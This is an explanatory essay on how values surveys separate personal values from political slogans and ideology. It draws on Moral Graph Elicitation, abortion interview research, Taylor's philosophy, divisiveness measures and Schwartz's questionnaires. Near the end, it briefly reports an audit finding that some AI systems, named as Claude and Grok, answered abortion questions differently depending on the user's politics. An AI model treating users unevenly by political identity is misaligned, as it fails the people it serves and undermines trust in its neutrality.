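# Separating personal values from political and ideological statements in surveys

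## What a values survey tries to measure

A values survey tries to measure what people consider important, usually to explain how they act and vote or to help an institution take their values into account. Researchers use questionnaires, interviews, and online platforms where people post statements and vote on each other's. In all these formats, many respondents answer questions about values with political positions or slogans (short public phrases that signal a side in a political dispute). Many of the field's methods aim to keep such answers out, sort them afterwards, or ask what lies behind them.

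### One reply, several readings

In 2023, 500 Americans took part in a trial of Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). In this procedure, a language model interviews people about their values, and they then judge which values are wiser in which contexts. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what the chatbot should consider in its answer. One was from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asking what to do. Some participants began with slogans, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives "Abortion is murder" as an example.

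As a policy preference, the reply means that the respondent wants the law to forbid abortion. It can also be a rule that the girl must not have an abortion, whatever her circumstances. Some people may use the phrase mainly to show which camp they belong to. For others it expresses a personal value, something they think is worth upholding in their own choices and not only as a means to something else. Such a person might try to protect those who cannot speak up in many situations.

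One person can make several kinds of statement at once. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce, a participant advising a girl considering an abortion gave, in a few lines, a rule (do what Jesus would want), a piece of advice (don't have the abortion), a statement about what is holy (life is sacred to God), two factual or metaphysical claims (the baby feels pain and has a soul) and a moral verdict ("You would be committing murder"). From the words alone, a reader can't tell which of these the participant cares about most, or which the participant would still hold to after being persuaded to give up the others.

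Bruce (2020), in *How Americans Understand Abortion*, gives good reason to think that the readings often don't go together, so the difference between them matters. Her team of five sociologists interviewed 217 people in six states in 2019, for an average of seventy-five minutes each. The interviews included the standard closed questions from Gallup and from the General Social Survey, a national survey that runs every two years, so Bruce could compare the option each person chose with the explanation they gave.

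Interviewees' moral views on abortion did not always indicate which policy they wanted. Many of those who morally opposed abortion called it murder, killing or the taking of a life, but fewer than half of the morally opposed wanted it illegal in all circumstances. Ian (the names are pseudonyms) said there was "no question" that life begins at conception, yet he wanted abortion legal under any circumstance because he did not see it as an issue for the government at all.

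People can also choose "illegal in all circumstances" without wanting a ban in every case. Anthony chose it although he thought abortion should be "a case-by-case thing", because he did not know who could judge the cases without bias. Jim would have made an exception if his wife's life were at risk, but he said he would give a telephone caller a plain "no". Bruce concludes that people use the answer "illegal" to signal things besides a wish for a ban, including a moral position, a dislike of exceptions, and distrust of whoever would decide.

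People at opposite ends of a table of positions can also base their answers on the same concern. Some interviewees who wanted a total ban worried about loopholes. Hamid, who wanted no legal restrictions, thought that exceptions to a rule are "the downfall of the law".

Bruce recruited interviewees partly by random mailing and partly by targeted search to fill quotas, so her interviews cannot be used to estimate how often a national poll misreads its respondents. They do show that polls misread ordinary people too, not only activists with elaborate views. Many interviewees also worked out their opinions as they spoke, so they may not always have had a settled value for a survey to measure.

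Closed questions can reveal little of this. Bruce told Camosy (2020), in *New study shows Americans have complicated views on abortion*, that the Gallup and General Social Survey questions give a useful big picture but leave hardly any space for exceptions or "connections to broader values". Half of her own interviewees picked "legal only under certain circumstances", and she points out in Scientific American's *Who Gets an Abortion in the U.S.?* that a basic questionnaire does not let people say which circumstances they mean.

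### Six terms

Researchers use the vocabulary loosely, and calling everything a person endorses a "value" causes much confusion. The table separates six things a respondent might express. Its entries for preferences and norms follow *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to represent what people value, and its entry for attitudes follows Bruce. The example of a rule comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first public account of the 2023 trial.

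| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A ranking of options, without the reason for it | Would rather have a ban on abortion than legal abortion |
| Attitude | A judgement that something is good or bad, right or wrong, for oneself or for others | "Abortion is wrong for me, but acceptable for someone else" |
| Norm | A rule or expectation that a community shares and follows | Members of a congregation bring hard decisions to their pastor |
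| Goal | A result that a person tries to bring about | Fewer unplanned pregnancies |
| Rule | An instruction to do or avoid something | "Talk to the local religious leader" |
| Value | Something a person treats as worth upholding in their own choices, not merely as a means | Seeking out people with more experience of life when a choice is hard |

A preference carries the least information of the six concepts. Edelman and colleagues observe that when someone puts career before relationships, the ranking looks the same whether it comes from the person's own ambition or from pressure by others. An attitude is wider than a preference and can have several parts, so Ian could judge abortion wrong and still want it legal. Anybody can make up a rule, but it becomes a norm only when a community accepts or practises it.

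Goals and rules are the easiest to mistake for values. Asking what a goal or rule is for often separates it from the value behind it. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that when a participant says the girl should talk to the local religious leader, the reason may be that she ought to have wise mentors, real people who can advise her well. Someone with no religion could share that reason but send her to an aunt instead.

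Single words such as "freedom" or "tradition" name something people uphold, but they leave open what a person who upholds it would do. Klingefjord and colleagues compare "freedom" with a criterion from an actual interview, whether one can help a girl find actions that affirm her autonomy. A reader can judge whether a piece of advice fits that criterion much more easily than whether it fits the word "freedom" alone.

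### Taylor's account of values

The table's definition of a value derives from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Klingefjord and colleagues credit him with defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A criterion is something a person checks options against. It is merely instrumental if it matters only because it helps to get something else.

Their example is choosing a restaurant for dinner with a dear friend you want to reconnect with. You look for a place that is open and that allows the intimacy you value in a friendship, and you rule out any restaurant that fails either criterion. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what you think a friendship should be. The restaurant has to be open for you to eat there, but nobody honours or cherishes its being open.

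Taylor's own account is more detailed than the formula, and the differences affect what a survey should ask. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires, wanting to be moved by some and not by others. Taylor then distinguished two ways of evaluating a desire. In weak evaluation, a person weighs what they feel like, as when someone on a beach hesitates between vanilla and strawberry ice cream. In strong evaluation, they sort desires by worth, as "higher and lower, virtuous and vicious". If a child is drowning, the person on the beach drops the ice cream because saving a life is worthier than enjoying a dessert, and because they would not want to be someone who felt otherwise.

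The phrase "not merely instrumental" is not enough to define a value, as the ice cream example shows. A taste for vanilla is not instrumental in any obvious way, since people eat vanilla ice cream because they like it. Yet Taylor classes it as a weak evaluation, and surely no one wants it in a survey of values. Klingefjord and colleagues in effect fix this by adding that a value must contain something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". They admit in a footnote that the line between intrinsic and instrumental is a bit vague.

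Taylor's account suggests a better check than repeatedly asking "what is it for?" Meijer points out that a person who preferred vanilla yesterday can prefer strawberry today without having to justify the change. A person who stopped caring whether people drown could not dismiss the change so easily, because it would seem strange and frightening. An interviewer can use this contrast by asking respondents how they would feel about themselves if they no longer cared about what they just named.

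None of these tests works on words alone. Edelman and colleagues treat "acquiring wealth" as a merely instrumental criterion that a values survey should leave out, and for most people that seems right. But suppose a man says he looks at the pay when he chooses a job, and his reason is that he supports his parents and thinks a good son does so. The pay is still instrumental, but it serves a value that only a further question would reveal.

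The reply "Abortion is murder" expresses a strong evaluation, since few English words rank an act lower than "murder", and Taylor would have no reason to dismiss it as a mere taste. But it may not meet the definition's requirement that a value be "used in choice". A respondent may sincerely believe that other people must not have abortions without ever having faced a decision in which that conviction guided them. A survey that follows the definition strictly will ask this respondent for a different value, one that has guided their own choices. A serious objection, which the definition does not answer, is that the survey may then lose a conviction that deserved to be recorded.

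Under this definition, a slogan may not reflect a personal value at all. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that people also adopt political positions because of peer pressure or for the feeling of a shared cause. People can also hold the same position for quite different values. For example, two people may both want organisations without bosses, one because she values hearing out those with little power, the other because he values efficiency and thinks large hierarchies waste effort.

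### Who needs the distinction

Social scientists who use values to explain political views need to measure the two separately. Suppose a researcher finds that people who score high on "respect for life" oppose abortion. If the score came from questions about abortion, it already measures opposition to abortion, so the finding doesn't explain why people hold that view.

They also need it to judge how deeply people disagree. The World Values Survey asks respondents around the world whether "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith," but not what faith or science protects in their lives. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which criticises the survey for this omission, believes that people would agree much more on the second question, and that disagreement about values is partly an illusion created by ideological commitments (its term for slogans and rules alike). This is a conjecture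 about the survey's respondents, since nobody has asked them the second question. The institute also has a stake in the claim, because it developed MGE and counts agreement between Republicans and Democrats among the procedure's main results.

Since 2023, the distinction has also had a practical use in projects that collect the public's values to guide AI systems. In Collective Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published that year, members of the public proposed and voted on statements, and those with the broadest support became principles for training a language model. The results included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice." Klingefjord and colleagues object that some of these statements look like policies and others like goals or vague aspirations, and that two people who vote for the same statement may have different values in mind. The objection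 is fair, though the platform had asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", which would tend to elicit rules.

Edelman and colleagues warn that a slogan like "Abolish the Police" may express loyalty to a group or abbreviate a worked-out view about public safety. If developers build the slogan into an AI system without knowing which it expresses, the people best at spreading slogans gain influence over how the system behaves. Three of the paper's lead authors also wrote the MGE paper, so the warning and the proposed remedy come largely from the same people.

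### Three strategies

Researchers have tried to separate personal values from political statements in three main ways.

Researchers can word the questions without politics. A questionnaire might ask respondents how important it is to them to follow their family's customs and never mention abortion, so they have no opportunity to say "Abortion is murder". The answers are easy to count and compare across thousands of people. But the researcher has to decide in advance which questions are free of political content, and a question about custom or authority may already favor one political side.

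Survey designers can let people write whatever they like and sort the statements afterwards. Other participants vote on "Abortion is murder" like any other statement, and a scoring rule determines how prominent it becomes. This keeps the respondents' own words. But votes measure how many people accept a statement, and in which groups, so a slogan that nearly everyone likes can become more prominent than a personal value that few people recognise.

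Another strategy is to interview people about their own choices. The interviewer starts from a statement such as "Abortion is murder" and asks about a time when the respondent had to make a hard decision and what they paid attention to while making it. MGE does this with a chatbot, which then writes a short description that the respondent can correct. Of the three strategies, this one comes closest to measuring values in Taylor's sense, but it also requires the most from respondents. They have to remember accurately how they chose and push back if the interviewer proposes wording that doesn't match what they meant. They also have to give it time. The median participant in the 2023 trial needed fifteen minutes for the whole procedure, which included judging other people's values after the interview.

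## What counts as ideological, political or divisive

Researchers have used at least four kinds of rule to separate political statements from personal values. A statement may count as political because of its purpose, because of the other beliefs that go with it, because people split over it, or because of its subject. These rules classify some ordinary sentences differently. The definition in the MGE paper also differs from the one the researchers applied to the 2023 trial.

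### Justifying a social order

In Definition 4.4 of the MGE paper, Klingefjord and colleagues define ideology by its function, calling a belief or statement ideological "if it aims at justifying one social order or political arrangement over another". "Defund the Police" fits this fairly well, since the people who chant it want cities to pay for public safety in a different way. A statement can be ideological in this sense without being false, extreme or rude. A calm argument that a town should sell its public housing because private landlords do more repairs also counts.

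Whether a statement counts as political depends on the speaker's aim, which a reader usually has to guess. For example, "Abortion is murder" is an argument for a law when it appears on a placard outside a legislature, but a woman who says it about her own decision thirty years ago may not have a law in mind.

Klingefjord and colleagues cite three works for the definition without quoting them: the literary theorist Terry Eagleton's *Ideology: An Introduction* (1991), a 2004 chapter by Sarah Joseph on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and John Macionis's textbook *Sociology* (2009). The word has a slightly different meaning in each. For Macionis, an ideology is a set of cultural beliefs that justify particular social arrangements, including patterns of inequality. This is close to Definition 4.4 but emphasizes existing arrangements. Habermas connected ideology with distorted communication, in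 which people accept an arrangement they might reject if they could discuss it without pressure.

Eagleton surveys many definitions of ideology and separates neutral senses from pejorative ones. In a neutral sense, an ideology is a body of ideas that a group uses to promote its interests, so trade unions have one and so do employers. In a pejorative sense, the ideas must also be false or misleading, usually in a way that helps those in power. He adds that the setting matters as much as the words. A couple's argument over who burnt the toast need not be ideological, but it becomes so when they start arguing about what men and women owe each other.

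Definition 4.4 is neutral in Eagleton's sense. It does not depend on whether a claim is true, and it covers people who want to overturn an arrangement as well as those who want to keep it.

### Beliefs that come in sets

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse treated ideology as a property of a person's whole set of opinions. Opinions form a belief system through constraint, meaning how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. For example, a man's opinions are constrained if his view on taxes helps you guess his view on foreign aid.

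Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample and found much more constraint among the candidates, whose opinions were more closely related to one another. In 1956 interviews about the parties and presidential candidates, only about 2.5 percent of the public relied on an abstract scale, such as liberal to conservative, to organise their answers. Political scientists have argued ever since about how much of the public's low constraint came from vague survey questions. Americans' opinions also match their party's more closely now than in the 1950s.

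On Converse's account, researchers can't tell whether a single reply is ideological just by reading it. "Abortion is murder" may be part of a belief system when an activist says it, if her views on schools and taxes are easy to predict from it. A churchgoer whose other opinions follow no clear pattern can say the same words.

This also means that an interviewer may find no political theory behind a slogan. In a footnote, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the people they have in mind as well-meaning participants who haven't thought much about an issue and defer to a slogan they picked up. That description fits Converse's public better than it fits Definition 4.4, because someone who repeats a phrase without having thought about it is hardly trying to justify one social order over another.

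### Statements that split people

A statement is divisive if one group mostly accepts it and another mostly rejects it, regardless of what it means. Suppose two groups, A and B, vote on a statement, and *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of each group that agree. The simplest measure of divisiveness is the gap |*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>|. If 90 percent of A and 10 percent of B agree, the gap is 0.8.

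*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two shares to measure the opposite quality, called bridging. Its data come from Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI. A statement's bridging score is the smaller of the two shares. Polis uses a related score, group-aware consensus, which multiplies them. A statement can have a low bridging score without being divisive. If 10 percent of each group accepts a statement, its bridging score is 0.1, the same as in the example above, but the gap between the groups is zero.

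The gap can also be zero when the population is evenly split, as happens if half of A and half of B agree with a statement. Its size depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Polis groups people who vote alike, whereas a pollster might group them by party membership, so the same statement can be divisive under one grouping but not the other.

Divisiveness can also be measured without fixed groups. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022) uses proposals from the 2022 French and Brazilian presidential elections. For each pair of proposals, it compares a proposal's score among the people who selected it with its score among those who did not, and averages the difference over all pairs. Divisiveness had little to do with popularity. The share of contests a proposal won accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in divisiveness in France and about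 12 percent in Brazil. The ranking by divisiveness also took more participants to settle than the ranking by agreement, so small surveys may not measure divisiveness reliably.

*Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (2023) uses a similar measure. Divisiveness is lowest when everyone agrees. When a population splits into two equal camps with exactly opposite rankings, divisiveness reaches its maximum for each camp's top-ranked issue. At most two issues can ever reach that maximum, so even total opposition between two camps does not make every issue equally divisive.

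Two people can also vote differently because they read a statement differently. One may take "Defund the Police" to mean closing the police department, and another may take it to mean moving some of the budget to social workers. Dong and colleagues measure this separately. They give raters a text and a concrete case, and ask whether the text permits the case and whether it prohibits it. If *x̄* is the average judgement that the case is allowed, on a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement on that case is 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*), which is 0 when the raters are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. The text's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all the cases.

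Researchers expected vague statements to appeal to both sides, because each side could read them its own way. They found no stable relationship between vagueness and appeal to both sides in four Polis datasets, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. The evidence is fairly thin, since language models did the rating. The models' scores correlated at only 0.48 with human ratings on a separate set of twenty campus speech policies, and nobody made that comparison for the Polis statements. Still, a researcher should not assume that a small gap between the two sides on a statement is due to vagueness.

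The vote gap also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, which is part of the idea of a "scissor statement", from Scott Alexander's short story *Sort by Controversial* (2018). The entry *scissors statements* on the online forum LessWrong defines the term as a statement chosen because it will start furious arguments between people who feel strongly about their opposing views. In the story, programmers train a neural network to predict which Reddit posts will be controversial. A scissor statement looks trivially true or trivially false to anyone who reads it alone, and the fighting starts when people discuss it.

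Scissor statements don't have to be political. In the opening of the story, the network first generates controversial scenarios about US politics, and the programmers then try it on themselves (audio version authorised by Alexander, 2021). In a passage that the blog Boing Boing quotes, four of them argue about a design decision in their own software. One calls it "stupid wrong garbage", and another insists it was the plan all along.

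Klingefjord and colleagues borrow the term when they write that values cards let them avoid "ideological scissor statements". They define "ideological" but not "scissor", as though the two always went together. Alexander's programmers show that a statement can be divisive without being ideological.

### Politics as a topic

Recent studies of conversations with chatbots mostly use a simpler rule and classify messages by topic. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) applied such a rule to 4.30 million public conversations, counting a message as political if it engages "real-world public power or the business of governing". This includes elections, courts, war and taxation, as well as practical dealings with the state, such as a complaint to an agency or a question about how a benefit works. It excludes office politics, role-play, and messages that merely contain a political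 word.

Zu had a language model screen the messages and a stronger one classify those that remained. A model from another company served as an independent check. About 3.9 percent of the conversations were political. On 3,000 messages that Zu coded by hand, the procedure found 92 percent of the political ones but also labeled 21 percent of the non-political ones as political. Zu accepts this error because he wants a broad measure of contact with public affairs.

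The label is far too broad for a values survey. Zu scores ideology separately, and only when users reveal a position. Under his instructions, asking "what is fascism?" is not a stance, but praising or condemning fascism is. Only 8.2 percent of the political conversations in WildChat, the largest of his three collections, contained a stance. Among political conversations that users had chosen to share publicly, the figure was 27.8 percent.

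A study with a stricter definition can still find a higher percentage of political conversations. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) requires a conversation to involve politics "substantially" and excludes casual mentions. Its classifier marked 1,493 of 42,300 American conversations from WildChat as political, or 3.5 percent. Zu used the broader definition and got 2.3 percent for North America from the same source. The samples and the models probably account for the difference, so such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers got them.

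A topic can also be political without being contested. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tests how six AI systems answer users with different political identities. The study counts abortion and Catalan independence as contested, and climate change and Nazism as settled. It uses pineapple on pizza as a control with nothing at stake.

### The prompt behind MGE's ratings

After the 2023 trial, Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know how ideological the participants had been when they started. They gave each participant's first message to a language model, together with the question the participant was answering, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. The prompt, printed in Appendix B.2 of their paper, describes a response as ideologically driven if it:

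- echoes political slogans or talking points and ignores the specifics of the question;
- includes strong normative judgements about the lives of others;
- aims to persuade the reader.

These scores are presented as ratings of how ideological the replies were under Definition 4.4, but the prompt doesn't contain the definition, and none of the prompt's three criteria mentions a social order or a political arrangement. The criterion about slogans comes closest, since a political slogan usually favours some arrangement. The other two would apply equally to non-political arguments, such as one about table manners.

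The questions in the trial made this worse because they asked for advice. In one, a parent said their ten-year-old refused to do his homework and spent all his time at the computer. Suppose a participant had answered, "Take the computer away. Parents who let a child play all day are failing him." That reply judges other people's lives and tries to persuade, so it meets two of the criteria although it isn't political. Another participant might have written that advice should back up the father, because a family works best with one person at its head. That answer defends a social order, but it could still get a low score because its tone is mild.

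The prompt also doesn't specify whether one criterion is enough or what separates a 3 from a 4. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report comparing the scores with human judgements. Zu did make such a comparison, but for the much simpler question of whether a message was political.

The highest-scoring reply to the abortion question shows the mismatch. In it, a participant told the girl to do what Jesus would want and warned her, "You would be committing murder". The high score makes sense by the prompt's criteria, because the reply condemns an act in the strongest terms, urges the girl not to do it, and comes close to a familiar slogan. But it doesn't really ignore the specifics, since the girl had described herself as a Christian.

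Under Definition 4.4, the case is much weaker. The participant made a religious judgement about one woman's act and mentioned no law, government or party. Her reply supports a political arrangement if a reader adds the premise that the state should forbid anything that is murder. That premise is natural, but Bruce's interviews are a reason not to assume it, since people in them who morally opposed abortion often did not want a total ban. The participant mentioned a political position only later in the interview, when she said she had changed her mind "about being prochoice", and the prompt scored only first messages.

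If a religious moral code counted as a social order, the definition could no longer separate ideology from ordinary morality, which is what MGE needs it for. A defender of the rating could argue that such a code does count, which would make the reply ideological, but "honour your father and mother" and most other moral rules would then be ideological too.

The prompt measures something closer to moral vehemence. Vehemence is worth measuring, because vehement participants may be the most likely to feel that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. But the trial's finding about how well ideological participants felt represented relies on these scores, so it describes participants who replied vehemently, whether or not they defended a political arrangement.

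### Five statements

The table applies each rule to five statements. Except for the high score for the reply about murder, the entries are judgements based on each rule's wording, because nobody has run all five statements through all the procedures.

| Statement | Justifies a social order (Definition 4.4) | Part of a belief system (Converse) | Splits groups (vote gap) | Political topic (Zu) | Score from MGE's prompt |
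|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Defund the Police" | Yes | For some speakers | Yes | Yes | High |
| "Don't do it. You would be committing murder" | Only with an added premise about the law | For some speakers | Probably | Doubtful | High |
| "Slavery should be illegal" | Yes | No, since almost everyone agrees | No | Yes | Low or middling |
| "Pineapple belongs on pizza" | No | No | Depends on the groups | No | Low |
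| "I want to appeal against my benefits decision" | No | No | No | Yes | Low |

Only the police slogan counts as political or divisive under nearly every rule, which may be why writers on the subject like to use it as an example. It is doubtful whether the reply about murder is on a political topic, because advice to one person about her pregnancy doesn't obviously involve public power. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* treats abortion as a political topic regardless of who is asking, so two studies that both classify by topic could label the same reply differently.

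The statement "Slavery should be illegal" justifies a political arrangement. The statement divided the United States in 1860 but divides almost nobody there today. Its meaning and aim haven't changed, so its entry for Definition 4.4 stays the same, but its entry for the vote gap reverses. Its entry under Converse also changes, because an opinion that everybody shares can't help predict a person's other beliefs, while this one would have helped a good deal in 1860.

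The pizza statement divides people without being political. Its gap would be large between groups that Polis formed from votes about food, but probably close to zero between Democrats and Republicans. A platform that hides statements with a large gap might therefore hide this one and keep the one about slavery. That result is acceptable for a project that collects values, but it is unrelated to ideology.

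### Abolitionists and the status quo

As worded, Definition 4.4 applies equally to socialists and libertarians, and to defenses of the status quo as well as calls for change. Under it, "The Constitution has served the country well, so leave it alone" is as ideological as a call to rewrite the Constitution.

The definition also covers causes that few people today would criticize as ideological. An abolitionist in 1850 was trying to justify one social order over another. Yet Edelman and colleagues, who include the MGE paper's authors, use the rejection of slavery as their example of genuine moral progress. They object that a model based on preferences would record it as an arbitrary shift in what people want. The two papers are consistent as long as "ideological" is used as a description and not a criticism.

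In Eagleton's terms, Klingefjord and colleagues define "ideological" neutrally but then use it pejoratively. They count it in MGE's favour that the interview about the abortion reply ended in "a substantial reduction in ideology", and they want the values that guide an AI system to rise above "factional, ideological warfare". By their definition, an abolitionist's conviction is ideological because it concerns a political arrangement, and their pejorative use of the word then makes that conviction something to reduce.

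Both options have drawbacks. One is to adopt a pejorative definition and reserve the word "ideology" for political beliefs that are false or that serve the powerful. Somebody would then have to decide which beliefs those are, and the survey would no longer be neutral. The other is to keep the neutral definition and stop treating a drop in ideology as a gain in itself. This seems better, though it removes one of the paper's arguments for the robustness of MGE.

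In practice, the definition is also harder on reformers than it looks. They have to name the arrangement they want to change and argue against it, while people who are content with it can often present it as common sense or just describe how they live. A slaveholder could have written that he tried to be a fair master and keep an orderly household, which takes slavery for granted without arguing for it. An abolitionist who wrote that slaveholders were stealing other people's lives and must stop would have met at least two of the three criteria in the rating prompt.

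In fairness to MGE, its interview doesn't exclude the abolitionist. The scores were used to analyse the trial afterwards, and every participant could describe a choice they had made, whatever their score. An abolitionist who had hidden a fugitive in his barn would have had plenty to describe, and more than one who had only signed petitions, though having less to describe doesn't settle whether the petitioner's conviction was a value.

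Researchers could check the rating prompt for political bias by having the model rate pairs of replies that match in tone and length but take opposite sides. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such check. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* gives some reason to run one, although it tested how AI systems answer people, not how they rate replies. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives.

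## Questionnaires that ask about values without naming political issues

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known values questionnaires that do not mention politics. They describe people who want different things from life and ask respondents how much they resemble each person.

### Portraits of other people

Schwartz's 1992 theory names ten basic values. In *Basic personal values underlie and give coherence to political values*, Schwartz, Caprara and colleagues (2014) treat these values as desirable goals that apply across situations, and define each value by the goal it expresses.

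| Group | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status, and control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms), tradition (respect for the customs of a culture or religion) |
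| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one knows well) |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure) |

The values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are easy to pursue together, while opposite values, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. An opinion that correlates positively with one value should therefore also correlate positively with that value's neighbours and negatively with the values opposite it.

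The Portrait Values Questionnaire contains 40 short portraits of people, matched to the respondent's gender. Three to six portraits measure each value. One of the portraits for universalism begins, "It is important to him to listen to people who are different from him." Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A twenty-item version, which Good Medicine's *twenty item values inventory (TwIVI)* reproduces, asks, "how much like you is this person?"

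The European Social Survey has used 21 portraits, which the interviewer introduces with "Now I will briefly describe some people," according to the German social science institute GESIS. Respondents never have to say that they value tradition, or know that the researcher is measuring whether they do.

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, and others rarely go above the middle of the scale. To correct for this, Schwartz and colleagues subtract each person's average rating from their score on each value. Here is a made-up example with three values:

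| Respondent | Tradition | Universalism | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, raw | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Anna, centred | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben, raw | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Anna's raw score for tradition is higher than Ben's. After centring, Ben's is higher, because tradition is his top priority and only second for Anna. Centring makes sense if values matter most when people have to choose between them. But centred scores can't show how much anyone cares about the values overall. The table would look the same if Ben cared deeply about all three values, Anna cared about none, and each had used the scale in their own way.

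Schwartz's basic values are also a broader category than personal values as defined earlier. His list includes hedonism and power, and many people want pleasure or status without thinking either is worth upholding. The portraits measure what people find important, whether or not they think it is worth upholding.

### From basic values to policies

Researchers who use these scores to explain politics usually distinguish three levels.

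| Level | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic value | A goal in a person's life | Respecting the customs of one's religion |
| Core political value | How society or government should work | "It is extremely important to protect our traditional religious and moral values" |
| Policy attitude | A particular law or decision | Abortion should be illegal |

Core political values are general beliefs about how society should be run. Researchers usually measure them by asking people whether they agree with prescriptions for society or government, such as "Police should have more powers to protect citizens." Schwartz and colleagues use eight of these values: traditional morality, blind patriotism, law and order, free enterprise, equality, civil liberties, foreign military intervention and accepting immigrants. They acknowledge that the last two are closer to specific attitudes, and that all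 eight could be called attitudes, since each is an evaluation of something political.

Schwartz, Caprara and Vecchione (2010), in *Basic Personal Values, Core Political Values, and Voting*, measured the basic values, core political values and vote of 1,699 adults before the Italian national election of 2006 and 1,030 after it. Basic values explained 22 to 53 percent of the variation in each of the eight political values. They also predicted how people voted, but only through the political values. For example, the importance someone gave to security helped predict their vote only because it helped predict their opinions on matters such as law and order.

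The paper concludes that basic values shape political values, which then shape the vote. The result fits that order but also the reverse. If voters took their political values from a party and then described their basic values to match, basic values would still be linked to the vote only through political values.

The later study by Schwartz and colleagues covered 15 countries. In the 12 that had never been communist, basic values explained between 17 percent (for military intervention) and 39 percent (for traditional morality) of the variation in political values. Age, gender, education and income together explained between 3 and 10 percent. Only the samples from Germany and Istanbul were representative. Elsewhere, respondents were mostly richer, more urban and better educated than the population, which may have made these background characteristics seem less important. In Germany and Turkey,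 background explained more of the variation in four of the eight political values, though still much less than basic values did.

In the non-communist countries, people who valued security, conformity and tradition tended to favour free enterprise, with correlations of about 0.17. In the three post-communist countries, Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine, they tended to oppose it, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.14. Schwartz and colleagues had predicted this reversal, reasoning that people who want stability would dislike the upheaval that capitalism had brought. Attitudes to equality also reversed. The same basic value can therefore lead people to opposite political views, depending on which arrangement seems safe to them.

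If the security portraits were a disguised test of right-wing opinion, people who scored high on them should have favoured free markets in Poland as well. They did not, which is a strong argument for measuring basic values separately.

### Two questionnaires closer to public disputes

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and others published in 2011, is also meant to measure something deeper than politics. According to moral foundations theory, people make instinctive judgements of right and wrong, and political camps differ because they weigh these judgements differently. The theory holds that liberals care most about harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity, which researchers call the binding foundations.

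Part of the questionnaire asks how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally are to moral judgement. Another part asks for agreement or disagreement with statements, including "Men and women each have different roles to play in society." That statement is meant to measure respect for authority, but a woman who defers to her parents, her boss and her priest could still reject it. It also expresses a position that feminists and their opponents have long disputed. It describes how society should be organised, whereas most of Schwartz's portraits describe what one person wants.

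Questions about loyalty and authority raise a further difficulty because respondents have to imagine whose authority is meant. A conservative may think of a police officer and a liberal of a public health official. Psychologists tested this in two experiments with 958 people by naming the group in the question. Conservatives still endorsed the binding foundations more than liberals did when the group was politically moderate, so whom respondents have in mind does not fully explain the difference. But both liberals and conservatives endorsed the foundations more strongly when the questions concerned their own group.

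The World Values Survey covers public disputes more openly. Respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale from "Incomes should be made more equal" to support for larger income differences. They also rate how justifiable abortion is. In a well-known set of questions, they choose the most important aims for their country, such as maintaining order or protecting freedom of speech. Researchers use these choices to classify people as materialist or postmaterialist.

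By the table above, these questions measure core political values or policy attitudes, despite the survey's name. That is fine for the survey's main purpose of tracking how societies differ and change. Some waves have also included a short set of Schwartz's portraits, so analysts can choose which level to study. Analysts risk circular reasoning when they use answers about income equality to explain votes for a party that promises it.

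### How item overlap inflates a correlation

This fault is called item overlap. A values questionnaire has it when its questions already contain the political content it is meant to explain.

A small amount of political content in a values questionnaire can have a large effect on the correlation between its scores and ideology. Suppose a researcher measures respect for tradition by averaging the answers to four questions. Three of them measure it perfectly, but the fourth measures political ideology instead. Suppose also that respect for tradition and ideology are uncorrelated in this population, and that answers to all four questions vary equally. The correlation between the average and ideology should be zero, but it is 1/√(3² + 1²), or about 0.32. Most of the correlations between basic and political values in the 15-country study are smaller than that.

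Item overlap is central to a long dispute about conservatism. Many psychologists have claimed that a need for security and certainty draws people to the right. Critics reply that some of the scales used to measure this need contain conservative content. They add that the claim neglects economic opinions and people's exposure to political discussion. Someone who doesn't follow politics may never have learned which views on taxes are supposed to go with a liking for order.

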